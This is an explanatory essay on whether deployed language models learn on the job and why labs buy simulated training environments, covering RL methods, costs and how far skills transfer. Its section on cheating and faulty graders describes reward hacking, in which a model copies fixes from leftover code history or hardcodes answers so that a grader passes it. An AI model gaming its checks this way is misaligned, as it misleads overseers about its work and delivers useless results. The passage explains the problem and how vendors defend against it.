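# Whether deployed AI models keep learning on the job, and why labs build task-specific training environments

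## How a language model is trained, released and used

AI companies pay for simulated workplaces where their language models practise narrow software tasks before release, such as building a table in a copy of Excel. Some people at the same companies expect that models will soon teach themselves such tasks on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) found this combination confusing. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job, practising these tasks before release looks pointless, and if they won't, human-like AI is probably not close.

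Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), predicted in December 2025 that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Continual learning means learning from a stream of experience while keeping earlier abilities. The survey post *Perspectives on continual learning* (2026) lists this forecast with much slower ones, including Andrej Karpathy's guess of about a decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it a good chance within "the next year or two" in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Anthropic also builds practice environments. Whether that contradicts the two Anthropic forecasts depends on what happens to a model before and after release.

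### Weights and pretraining

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a short word or part of a longer one. To write an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

A language model turns its input into probabilities through a very long calculation, and its weights are the numbers in that calculation that training can adjust. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, about 49 billion of which take part in producing any one token. The news outlet Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn* that the weights start out as random numbers, and that learning in the strict sense means changing them.

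Most of that change comes from pretraining. The developer feeds the model a huge collection of web pages, books, papers and code, and at each position the model has to predict the next token. A single number, the loss, measures how badly it did:

loss = −log p_w(actual next token | text so far)

Here p_w is the probability that the model gives with its current weights w. If it gave the right token a probability of 20%, the loss would be about 1.61, and at 25% it would be about 1.39. The training program works out which direction of change in each weight would have lowered the loss, and moves each weight a tiny step that way. Then it does the same with the next batch of text. Grammar and facts such as the capital of Peru end up spread across the weights, without anyone entering them, because they help with prediction.

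The most fully documented recent example is small by commercial standards. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data, code and intermediate stages of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. Their 32-billion-weight model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in the main phase. A shorter phase called midtraining used text chosen to strengthen maths, code and general knowledge, and a final phase used long documents. The three phases took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips. The team saved checkpoints along the way, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. A checkpoint is an ordinary (if very large) file, and anyone who has it can run the model exactly as it was then or continue training from there.

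DeepSeek's larger model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, far more than any human reads. Amodei conceded to Patel that this is a real difference in sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets out of a given amount of experience. His partial explanation is that models start more or less as blank slates and people don't, so pretraining has to do some of what evolution did for us. That may be right, but it is an analogy, and Amodei himself called the difference a puzzle.

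### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A freshly pretrained model continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. The stages that turn it into something useful are called post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first in most recipes. The developer collects examples of requests paired with good responses and trains the model to predict the responses, with the same loss as before. For work with software, the response can be a whole record of a job done well, including each command, each click and the final file. This works well where good examples are easy to get, but the model depends on what the examples contain, and a person or another model has to produce them.

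Reinforcement learning, or RL, needs no model answer, only a way of checking one. The variety that matters most here uses automatic checks, such as comparing a maths result with the known answer or running a program's tests. One round goes roughly like this:

1. The model gets a task and makes several separate attempts at it.
2. A grader, which is the automatic check, gives each attempt a score.
3. The training program adjusts the weights so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so.

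For the third step, DeepSeek uses a method called GRPO, which compares the score of each attempt at a task with the average score for the group. Suppose the model attempts a task eight times, and two attempts pass, scoring 1, while six fail, scoring 0. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above it and each failing one is 0.25 below. These differences, which the standard version also rescales, determine the direction and strength of each attempt's effect on the weights. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in and around this business for the research institute Epoch AI, give this as the reason tasks must be hard but not impossible.

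So RL requires many attempts. Each may run to thousands of tokens and yield one score at the end. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into Olmo 3, finds that generating attempts takes most of the time and electricity, and updating the weights takes the rest.

Real training recipes are more complicated than pretraining, then fine-tuning, then RL. DeepSeek uses fine-tuning and then RL to train a separate specialist model for each field, such as maths, coding or agent work, and then trains one final model to imitate them all. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes an open family of models, reports that maths RL made the smallest model's outputs collapse into too little variety, so its training alternated between maths and code. Ettinger and colleagues ran RL directly on a pretrained model, without fine-tuning it first, as a research tool. In all these recipes,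 what the model gains from practice is stored in the weights of a checkpoint before any customer uses the model.

### Release

To release a model, the company picks a checkpoint, tests it, and puts copies on its servers. From then on the weights normally stay as they are. Anthropic is unusually explicit about this. Its *Model IDs and versioning* tells developers that the company does not update the weights behind an existing model name and that an updated model gets a new name.

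Every session, for every customer, therefore starts from the same checkpoint. Telling the model that it did a good job does not change its weights, as Transformer points out. When a chatbot seems to remember somebody from last week, it is usually because the software around the model saved some text in a database and gave it to the model again. The best-known exception is Cursor's code-completion model, which the company keeps training on what users accept, but the big general models do not work that way.

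Users sometimes notice that a model behaves differently under the same name. Anthropic attributes this to changes in the systems around the weights, including safety filters and the software that picks tokens from the probabilities. A change in behavior therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned anything while deployed.

The selection of checkpoints on offer does change, and lately it has changed quickly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, that model came out on June 9, 2026, with training data up to January. Claude Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, and Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to the release table at endoflife.date. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Fable 5.2, so its training data ended about five months before its release.

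Developers keep old versions running alongside new ones for a while, then retire them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises customers at least 60 days' notice before a retirement and advises them to test their applications on the replacement well in advance. For instance, Anthropic gave notice on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom *Perspectives on continual learning* quotes, regards this cycle as a kind of continual learning already, since "every few months the model gets better". He adds that a customer who trained private knowledge into one version's weights would have to do it again for the next version or stay a model behind. His view has some merit, but the cycle delivers the same improvement to everybody. A new version may be better at spreadsheets in general, but it won't have learned one firm's spreadsheet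 preferences unless they were in the training data.

### Context and in-context learning

The model gets that kind of knowledge from its context, which is all the text it can read while it works. The context contains the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, any files it has opened, and the results of commands it has run. The probability in the formula for the loss depended on the weights w and on the text so far. Training changes the weights, while using the model changes only the text.

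Changing the text a model is given can greatly change its output. Suppose someone at a firm asks a model to draft invoices, and the model writes the date as "December 5, 2026". The user replies that the firm always writes 2026-12-05. The model then uses that form in the next two invoices and in the covering letter, which nobody had mentioned. The correction is now part of the text from which the model predicts every later token, and it makes "2026-12-05" by far the most likely continuation. This kind of improvement, which comes from what is in the context and not from any change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

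The model can also infer a rule from examples. If a user pastes in three old invoices and says nothing about dates, it can work out from them how to write the dates. Amodei described to Patel an early example from around the time of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, in which the model was given a list of house sizes and prices and continued the pattern. It was thus doing a rough linear regression, though it had never seen that exact problem.

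Then the user closes the session. The next morning a new one opens from the same checkpoint with an empty context, and the first invoice is dated "December 6, 2026". The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this gap to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. The standard remedy, called external memory, is to save a note ("dates as YYYY-MM-DD") that the harness, the software that runs the model, adds to the context each session. This works well for date formats, but it is much less obvious that it works for everything an employee learns in six months.

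The context is also finite. Anthropic's current models accept up to a million tokens, which Amodei compares to days or weeks of human reading. Long contexts take a lot of memory because the model keeps a detailed working record of every token it has read. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel calculates that this record grows by about 320 kilobytes per token of context for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Dividing the size of the model's weights by the number of tokens in pretraining gives only 0.075 bits per token, about 35 million times less. The comparison is crude, since a working record and a set of weights do not store the same kind of thing, but it helps explain why a model can quote a document it has just read and only vaguely recall one from pretraining, and why nobody keeps every session open indefinitely. Engineers are reducing the memory needed.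 *DeepSeek-V4* reports a record one-tenth the size of its predecessor's at a million tokens.

### Doing, improving and retaining

People who argue about whether models "learn on the job" often mean different abilities. Suppose a model has to file expense claims in a program that wasn't part of its training.

The model might get the first claim right by generalising, which means applying what it learned elsewhere to a task it has not practised. It would not necessarily have learned anything new, and a model that could generalise to every program would have little need to learn more.

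The model might instead fail twice, read the error message, discover that the program requires a project code before it accepts a receipt, and file the next thirty claims without trouble. This improvement within a session happens in the context. A model can be good at improving this way even if it does poorly on its first try with unfamiliar software.

If a new session the next day starts with the same two failures, the improvement did not last. The model might have preserved it by saving a note about the project code, which would not have changed its weights. Further training on the day's work might also have preserved it, perhaps for every user of the model rather than only this one.

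A test can easily measure one of these abilities and miss the others. A benchmark that opens a fresh session for each task shows how well a model does at first, but it cannot show whether the fortieth claim goes better than the first. A long session can show improvement, but not whether the model retains any of it the next day. If the developer had bought a copy of the expense program and trained the model in it before release, the model might file perfect claims from the start without showing any of the three abilities.

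Amodei told Patel that learning in context already resembles human learning on the job, though it is "a little weaker and a little short term". He described continual learning as a further capability that Anthropic was still working on, and he thinks AI could achieve most of its economic effects without it. Patel agrees that models are getting better within a session, partly because of RL, but objects that a model loses whatever it worked out about a particular company when the session ends.

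## What a training environment is and what it costs

A lab that wants a model to file expense claims correctly on the first try can have it practise in a copy of the expense program before release. The copy and the actions the model can take in it make up a training environment. The environment records its state (which claims exist and which receipts go with them) and updates it after every action. The lab then adds tasks, each consisting of a written assignment and a grader. Barber and Denain warn that people in the industry use these words loosely and that the line between an environment and a task is somewhat blurred.

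### A code repository and a spreadsheet

A coding environment starts from a repository, which is a folder with a program's files and the history of changes to them. The builder rewinds the repository to a moment when the program had a known bug. Programmers usually write tests along with a program, which are short scripts that run a piece of it and compare the result with the correct one. At least one of these tests fails on the rewound version. The model gets a description of the bug and can open files, edit them and run commands. When it stops, the grader runs the tests. The attempt scores 1 if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still pass, and 0 otherwise.

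All this usually happens in a container, a sealed-off virtual computer that the lab can start in many identical copies and delete afterwards. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, mention systems that keep more than 10,000 running at once. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.)

In a clone of Excel, the state is a workbook with its sheets, cells and formulas. The model may work from screenshots and send back clicks and keystrokes, or it may send commands to the program directly. One task might be to build a pivot table that groups a raw list of sales by region and shows the revenue for each. The grader compares the finished workbook with a reference solution. Scale AI, which sells environments, says its graders check for actual changes in the system, so a model gets no credit for just saying the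 table is ready. The lab can then reset the workbook for the next attempt.

Building a copy of a spreadsheet program takes a lot of work, but the copy can then support hundreds of tasks. A coding environment often contains only one task, because preparing another repository costs little.

Newer environments combine several programs. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data vendor Mercor, described a legal one in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a project they had worked on and outlined the emails, messages and files that would have accompanied it. Mercor filled in the documents and loaded them into clones of Google's office programs. In one task, the model has to compare the maximum total liability of two oil companies, and the grader is a rubric, a list of points that a correct answer must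 contain. Kourabi and Patel describe software tasks in which a simulated colleague messages the model on Slack halfway through to ask for a different feature. Unlike a single bug report, this tests whether the model can change course.

### From scores to weights

Suppose the model gets the pivot table right in two attempts out of eight. As in the earlier example of GRPO, each success stands at +0.75 and each failure at −0.25. The standard version of the method then divides by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how spread out they are:

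A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Here r_i is the score of attempt i, and A_i is its "advantage", the number used in training. With two scores of 1 and six of 0, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

The next step resembles pretraining, in which the training program adjusted the weights to raise log p_w of the token that came next in the text. Now the program does this for the tokens the model wrote during an attempt, and multiplies the adjustment by A_i. Those tokens become more probable if A_i is positive and less probable if it is negative. The method also limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities, because a model that changes too much based on eight attempts may get worse at other tasks.

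Every token in an attempt gets the same multiplier. If a successful attempt began by opening the wrong menu, training makes that mistake slightly more likely too. Over many groups, the same mistake also appears in failed attempts, where training makes it less likely, so the effects roughly cancel. Training therefore needs many attempts to distinguish the steps that helped.

Because a group of eight failures, or of 64, teaches the model nothing, several people told Barber and Denain that they want a minimum pass rate of around 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model passes with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which gives:

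| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% | 47% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 3% | 22% | 86% | 98% |
| 30% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

At a 2% pass rate, a lab that makes 64 attempts per task will waste about a quarter of its groups of attempts, and one that makes 128 will waste about one in thirteen. At lower pass rates, the waste climbs quickly. If the pass rate is zero, the task may be impossible, perhaps because a file is missing, so buyers want to know that a person has solved it without seeing the answer. Foody's rule of thumb is that a task suits a model that usually fails on a single try but succeeds once or twice in 16.

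Pass rates also change during training. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks that the model passes 0%, 5% and 30% of the time, because some of the 0% tasks become solvable after the model has practised on the others. The interviewee also suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A set of tasks therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and the need for harder ones is one reason vendors get repeat orders.

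Labs use environments mainly for RL. An employee of one startup estimated that customers ask for RL environments 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks. Labs also save the records of successful attempts and use them as examples for supervised fine-tuning or midtraining. One founder thought that labs further behind do this more, because large-scale RL is hard to get running and adding good examples to a fine-tuning set is easy.

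### What labs pay

Most of what outsiders know about prices comes from Barber and Denain's interviews, published in early 2026. They spoke with nine people and got written answers from nine more, across environment startups, smaller AI labs and leading AI labs. They quote people by role, not by name. The prices are ones these people remembered or had heard, and founders who sell environments have an incentive to describe a lively market. Still, several respondents independently gave similar numbers.

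A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though in rare cases an especially complex software task can reach $20,000. For the environment itself, Kourabi and Patel put a simple copy of a website at about $20,000, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of something like Slack. The blogger andersonbcdefg writes in *Don't build an RL environment startup* that clones of Salesforce and the project tracker Linear cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions. Two founders agreed that exclusive access raises an environment's price four or five times. Whole contracts often cost six or seven figures a quarter.

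Foody later gave Sequoia Capital a wider range for tasks, $50 to $10,000. He explained that if an expert needs ten hours to write a task and earns $150 an hour, the task costs $1,500 before any profit. Mercor's accounts also suggest that labor is a large part of the cost. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, reports that the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers, and paid around two thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

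The simulated software often costs much less than the tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to train its ChatGPT Agent. Three hundred copies at $20,000 each would cost $6 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. Foody said that some leading labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, a price he also mentioned, one such lab would spend $100 million a month. That is about Mercor's average monthly revenue from all its customers in the first half of the year, which probably means that the largest orders are for cheaper tasks or that few labs buy at that rate for long.

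The tasks that labs want to simulate have also changed. Maths and coding came first because their answers are easy to check. Coding is still in heavy demand, but Barber and Denain also found significant growth in enterprise workflows, such as filing an expense report, updating a customer database or turning a brief into slides. One founder expected these to "explode" during 2026 because they are valuable to businesses and a grader can often check them. The tasks are also getting longer. Foody said that agents mostly do not yet train on tasks of more than ten hours, and he wants to build ones that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. He also wants more simulated coworkers. Most people he asks say that 60 or 70% of their work involves other people, and he guesses that about 1% of the tests for AI models measure such work.

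### The compute bill

Labs pay for the compute to train on a task as well as for the task itself. Mechanize, a company that sells software-engineering environments, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on compute per task during RL. For example, a lab would spend that much on 320 attempts (64 at each of five points in training) at $7.50 each (500,000 tokens at $15 per million).

Mechanize's founders use the comparison to argue for expensive tasks. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) write that a buyer with a fixed budget can get either a few carefully made tasks or many program-generated ones, which tend to be less varied and to give weaker feedback. If compute costs $2,400 either way, replacing a $200 task with a $2,000 one raises the total by about 70%, from $2,600 to $4,400. That may be worth paying if the cheap task teaches the model little.

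Mechanize's reasoning is sound, but it sells expensive environments, and its estimate of $2,400 in compute per task is uncertain. At $1 an attempt, the same 320 attempts would cost $320. Foody describes a real training run with a similar cost, in which Mercor spent about $500,000 on compute, or roughly $280 per task, to train the open model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 professional tasks. The model's score on the corporate-law portion rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. If those tasks had cost $2,000 each, the total would have been $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the compute. Compute therefore doesn't always cost far more than the task, though Mechanize may be closer to right about its own customers, since a leading lab training a larger model on longer attempts would spend more.

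Running the simulated computers also adds to the cost. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pesut and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of running them and argues that even small savings per attempt add up across a training run.

The best-known figure for a whole company comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which they put at around $19 billion for 2026. They conclude that spending on compute will far exceed spending on environments, even allowing for Anthropic's smaller size.

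Anthropic's IPO filings have since made a direct comparison possible. The company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that this expense rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026 from the same period a year earlier, which implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion. Together, the two reports imply spending of roughly $22 billion in the twelve months from October 2025, approximately the year the talks covered. A billion dollars would be just under 5% of that.

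The $22 billion includes the cost of serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. If that share, about two thirds, was typical of the whole twelve months, the billion would equal about 7% of the spending on those three uses. At the time of the talks, it was close to 14% of the year's entire compute bill. Compute spending is still growing. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* puts it at about $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of commitments, nearly all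 for compute and infrastructure, fall due in the year to September 2027.

Anthropic's actual spending on environments is much less clear. The billion was only under discussion, and the breakdown by Tom's Hardware doesn't list environments separately. Vendors' sales aren't a reliable measure either, because the big vendors also sell other kinds of data. Foody put Mercor's gross sales at $250 million in its latest month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*, but that covers all sales to its more than 100 customers. Scale AI says that nearly half of its new data projects for training involve environments. Labs also build some environments themselves, which avoids the vendors' margins and keeps their training priorities private. Spending across the industry may well be several billion dollars a year by now, but these figures aren't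 enough to estimate it with any confidence.

### Cheating and faulty graders

Training rewards whatever the grader accepts, so a model can score highly without doing the task. This is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees repeatedly named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment.

In a coding environment, the builder rewinds the repository to a point before the bug was fixed, but may carelessly leave the later history in the folder. The model can then copy the fix from that history and pass every test. It might also find the solution on the web if the container has internet access. In the spreadsheet task, a grader that compares only the numbers would accept a table the model had typed in by hand, even though that table would be wrong as soon as anyone changed the sales data.

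GRPO rewards such an attempt as much as an honest one. If one of the two successes out of eight was a lookup, it also gets +0.75, and the model becomes more likely to look up answers. In the next round, perhaps three attempts do it. The pass rate rises and training appears to be going well, but the model is getting better at a trick that is useless on a customer's bug, where there is no future version of the code to consult.

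Grader errors do more damage on hard tasks. If a model solves a task in 2% of its attempts and the grader wrongly accepts 1% of the failures, 1,000 attempts will produce 20 real successes and about 10 false ones, so about a third of the attempts that training reinforces are failures. On a task with a 30% pass rate, the same grader would accept about 7 false successes alongside 300 real ones. The rescaling in GRPO amplifies the problem. A lone success among 64 attempts gets an advantage of about +7.9, against −0.13 for each failure, so if the grader was wrong about that one attempt, training strongly reinforces a failure. Labs want hard tasks because models learn nothing from easy ones, and hard tasks need the most accurate graders.

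A grader can also be too strict or too crude. There may be ten good ways to build a slide deck, and a rubric based on one of them will penalise the other nine. A researcher at one of the smaller labs pointed out that tests have a related weakness, because many different fixes may pass and get the same score even though some are much better engineered than others.

Vendors deal with this by trying their graders out. Mercor has the model make about ten attempts at a task, scores them, and then uses people and other AI models to check whether the scores match what the attempts deserve. Foody's standard is that a rubric should rank 100 attempts as human experts would. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to close the loopholes. Models had become less prone to reward hacking over the preceding year, they note, and it was still the top concern. (Released products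 that learn from their users have a version of the problem too, without a sealed container around it.)

The simulated software can also be bad. A researcher at one lab complained that many website clones are buggy programs thrown together by an AI model, and called many of the environments on offer useless. Ross Taylor, a former research lead at Meta, told TechCrunch that even the best public environments usually need serious changes before they work, according to Greenbot's *Silicon Valley turns to virtual environments to teach AI*. A model that practises on a broken copy of a website may learn to get around bugs that the real site does not have.

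Founders said that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to supervise. Someone has to check that the accountant or lawyer hired to write tasks has not simply asked a chatbot for them. One founder said the only thing stopping the company from selling more was the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality.

### How much models build themselves

Models already do much of the work of building coding environments. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public project that starts with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from about 30,000 repositories. It keeps those that resolved a clearly described problem and changed the tests. A language model reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing it. The system then runs the tests before and after the human programmer's fix. At least one test must fail before the fix, and every failing test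 must pass after it without any others breaking. This leaves 21,336 usable tasks, about 5% of the original pull requests.

Another project, SWE-smith, installs a working program and has a model add bugs to it by introducing subtle errors, undoing past fixes, or combining several small bugs into a larger one. It keeps each result that breaks at least one test. Kourabi and Patel believe the leading labs do something similar with private code. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks drawn from GitHub, the main site where programmers share code.

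This works because the tests check the builder's output. If a model writes bad installation instructions, the program won't run, and the system discards the task. Legal memos and slide decks usually have no such check. Foody said that models now do much of the work of filling his environments with documents and help experts draft tasks and rubrics, but that people still write most of the tasks. He argued that a lab trying to improve Claude Fable can't rely on Fable to list its own mistakes. Fable might get half of the criteria right, which is too noisy to train on.

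Foody's argument is plausible where judging the work is about as hard as doing it, though he sells human expertise and would be expected to find it indispensable. He conceded several exceptions. In maths, a model can check its answer. In cybersecurity, one model can attack a system while another defends it, and the outcome provides the score. A weaker model can also learn from tasks written by a stronger one, which helps labs that are catching up but not the lab with the best model. His own company, Mercor, seems to be automating what it can. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that it spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, though this presumably excludes the much larger sums it pays to contractors.

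## How far trained skills carry over to new tasks

A lab can have a model practise in a copy of one expense program, but the lab's customers use dozens of others, and most also want help with work unrelated to expenses. The practice is much more useful if it also helps with those other programs and tasks.

How much training helps with a new task depends on how much that task differs from the ones the model practised. Suppose the model has practised on a thousand expense claims in one program. A new claim in the same program differs least. A claim in another company's expense program, with different menus and error messages, differs more. The model might also have to close a whole month's accounts, which takes hundreds of actions instead of the ten needed for a claim, or do the work of a different occupation, such as planning nurses' shifts. Length is partly independent of the other differences,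 since a very long task can still use familiar software.

Studies that report "generalisation" often test only transfer between similar tasks. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of RL research in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta. They write that much of the evidence concerns cases like shopping on eBay after practising on Amazon, whereas they wanted to study transfer to tasks with quite different tools and goals.

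### New tasks in the same environment

Skills carry over well between tasks in the same environment. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small open models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, in five text environments: an online shop, a set of questions to answer with a search engine, a house full of objects, a grid world, and a crafting game based on Minecraft. They classed each task as easy or hard by how often the larger model succeeded at it before training. After practising only on the easy shopping tasks, the larger model raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Practising on the hard tasks themselves raised it to 81.4, so the easy tasks gave nearly the same benefit.

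Training on easy questions helped less in search, raising the score on hard ones only from 10.4 to 21.1. One plausible explanation is that the untrained model mostly lacked the basics of operating the shop, which easy tasks teach as well as hard ones do, while hard search questions still require finding obscure information.

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with a much larger model. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training environments. The one they used simulates an online retailer of computer parts, with more than 2,500 customers, orders, products and other records, and 23 functions that a model can call to read or change them. After training on 1,000 customer-support tasks, GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion weights, passed 36.8% of 150 other tasks from the same simulated retailer, up from 25.4%. Anthropic's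 Claude Opus 4.5 passed 33.5% of them without this training.

### New software

The gains shrink sharply when the software changes. Xi and colleagues took each model they had trained in one environment and tested it in the other four. The 7-billion-weight model changed as follows, in points out of 100:

| Practised in | Change there | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
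| Search | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| House | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained 41.5 points on tasks it had practised and 3.4 points on other tasks, about a twelfth as much. The smaller model's gain on other tasks was a slightly smaller fraction of its gain on practised ones.

Training in environments that weren't designed to teach shopping could raise or lower the model's shop score. Training in search raised it by 18.5 points, probably because the shop has a search box too. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the box, while the trained one searched for the key details. Training in the grid world cut the shop score from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to rely on that list, which the shop doesn't provide.

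Liu and colleagues got worse results. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in one of four environments and tested it in the others, starting from two slightly different versions of the model. In 16 of 18 comparisons, training in one environment lowered the model's score in another. For example, training in the house raised success there by 60.6 points but lowered success in a simulated science laboratory from 18% to 10%. This is surprising because the laboratory involves much the same work as the house (picking things up, opening containers), with more equipment.

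The difference between the two studies may come from where the models started. Both versions that Liu and colleagues started with had already practised a little in the shop, and one had also seen examples from the house and the laboratory, so they had more to forget. Xi and colleagues used ordinary released models that could often barely operate the environments, so almost any practice at taking actions could help. In both studies, what carried over was small compared with the gain in the environment where the model trained.

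Liu and colleagues also compared how well the model kept its other skills after training in different environments. Realism didn't seem to matter much: practice in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, preserved other skills better than practice in the more realistic house. The better environments gave the model more text to read at each step and required longer plans. Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, as the researchers admit, so they tested part of it directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the house, the shop and the puzzle. Scores on other tasks improved in all six comparisons, by between 6% and 43% relative to training without the added details. One version of the model succeeded at 21.9% of the household tasks before training, 17% after ordinary practice in the shop, and 25.8% after practice in the shop with the added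 details. A vendor could add such details to an existing environment very cheaply.

How well skills carry over also depends on the training method. *SEAL* (2026) describes a method in which the environment changes along with the model that practises in it. With ordinary RL on 400 examples, three models improved by 3.5 to 16.75 points on the tool-use benchmark they had trained for, but by only about one point on average on other benchmarks. With the new method, the gains on those other benchmarks were 2.2 to 4.3 times as large. Its best result was in a simulated retail service desk, where a 7-billion-weight model went from 16.7% to 26.3%. These are single runs, so some of the differences may be luck.

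### Larger models and broader practice

Most of these experiments trained models far smaller than the ones labs sell, and trained them in only one environment at a time. There are reasons to expect better results from a large model trained in many environments.

GLM 4.6, the model trained on tasks at the computer-parts retailer, also improved on outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on τ²-Bench Retail, which tests customer service at a different shop. It also rose from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks across 32 applications. Those tasks, which include managing servers and marking coursework, are less like the retailer's. The 6.8-point gain on Toolathlon is about 60% of the 11.4 points the model gained on the retailer's tasks. In Xi and colleagues' experiment, the equivalent figure was about 8%.

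The size of the model may account for some of this large difference. The tests also had more in common. Looking up an order, checking a date and then updating a record is much the same task in a computer shop as in many office programs. Mehta and colleagues report that the gains were broadest in this kind of work. Even so, the trained model passed only 13% of the monitoring tasks and 8% of the tasks in Notion, a note-taking program.

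They credit the results to the quality and realism of their environment, but they have a commercial interest in that explanation because their company sells expensive environments. They didn't train the same model in a cheap environment for comparison, so the experiment shows that this environment helped but can't show that its realism was the reason. Liu and colleagues' result with the box puzzle is some evidence that realism wasn't the reason, although they used a much smaller model.

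*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) comes closer to comparing broad and narrow practice. DeepSeek had a model build 1,827 small environments, each with its own data and functions, and 4,417 tasks for them. One task is to plan a three-day trip in which a more expensive hotel lowers the spending limit for meals and tickets. Finding a plan that meets every condition is hard, but a short program can check whether a plan does. DeepSeek kept only tasks for which at least one of 100 attempts succeeded.

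DeepSeek then took a version of its model that had been through fine-tuning but not RL, and trained it only on these tasks. It improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks that did not use the training environments. Another version, trained with RL only on coding and search, did not improve on them. This is the clearest evidence that practice at coding does not automatically make a model good at operating other software, even though both involve taking many actions in sequence and reading the results. However, *DeepSeek-V3.2* shows the improvement only in a chart, and the two versions may have differed in other ways.

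The comparison also weakens the case for copying particular programs. If training on thousands of invented tools can improve performance on real ones, a lab may not need a faithful copy of every product, and might get better results from many varied, cheap environments. In DeepSeek's tasks, however, the model called functions directly. A program that a model can only use by clicking may still need its own copy.

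### A different kind of work

Moving to a different occupation usually changes the software, the knowledge and the type of decision at once, and few experiments separate these changes. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) partly separates them by generating environments from mechanisms with known solutions and sorting the tests by what differs from training.

On held-back tasks of the kinds it had practised, the model's average score rose by 0.56. The gain was no smaller on new kinds of optimisation problem, at 0.63. It fell to 0.24 and 0.16 on two more distant groups of tasks, where the structure of the decision had changed or the model could make fewer test moves before committing itself. The model also improved on outside benchmarks, with its score for the quality of travel plans, for example, rising from 0.700 to 0.794. These results are more encouraging than those in Xi and colleagues'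 study, since a quarter to two fifths of the gain remained even in the distant groups.

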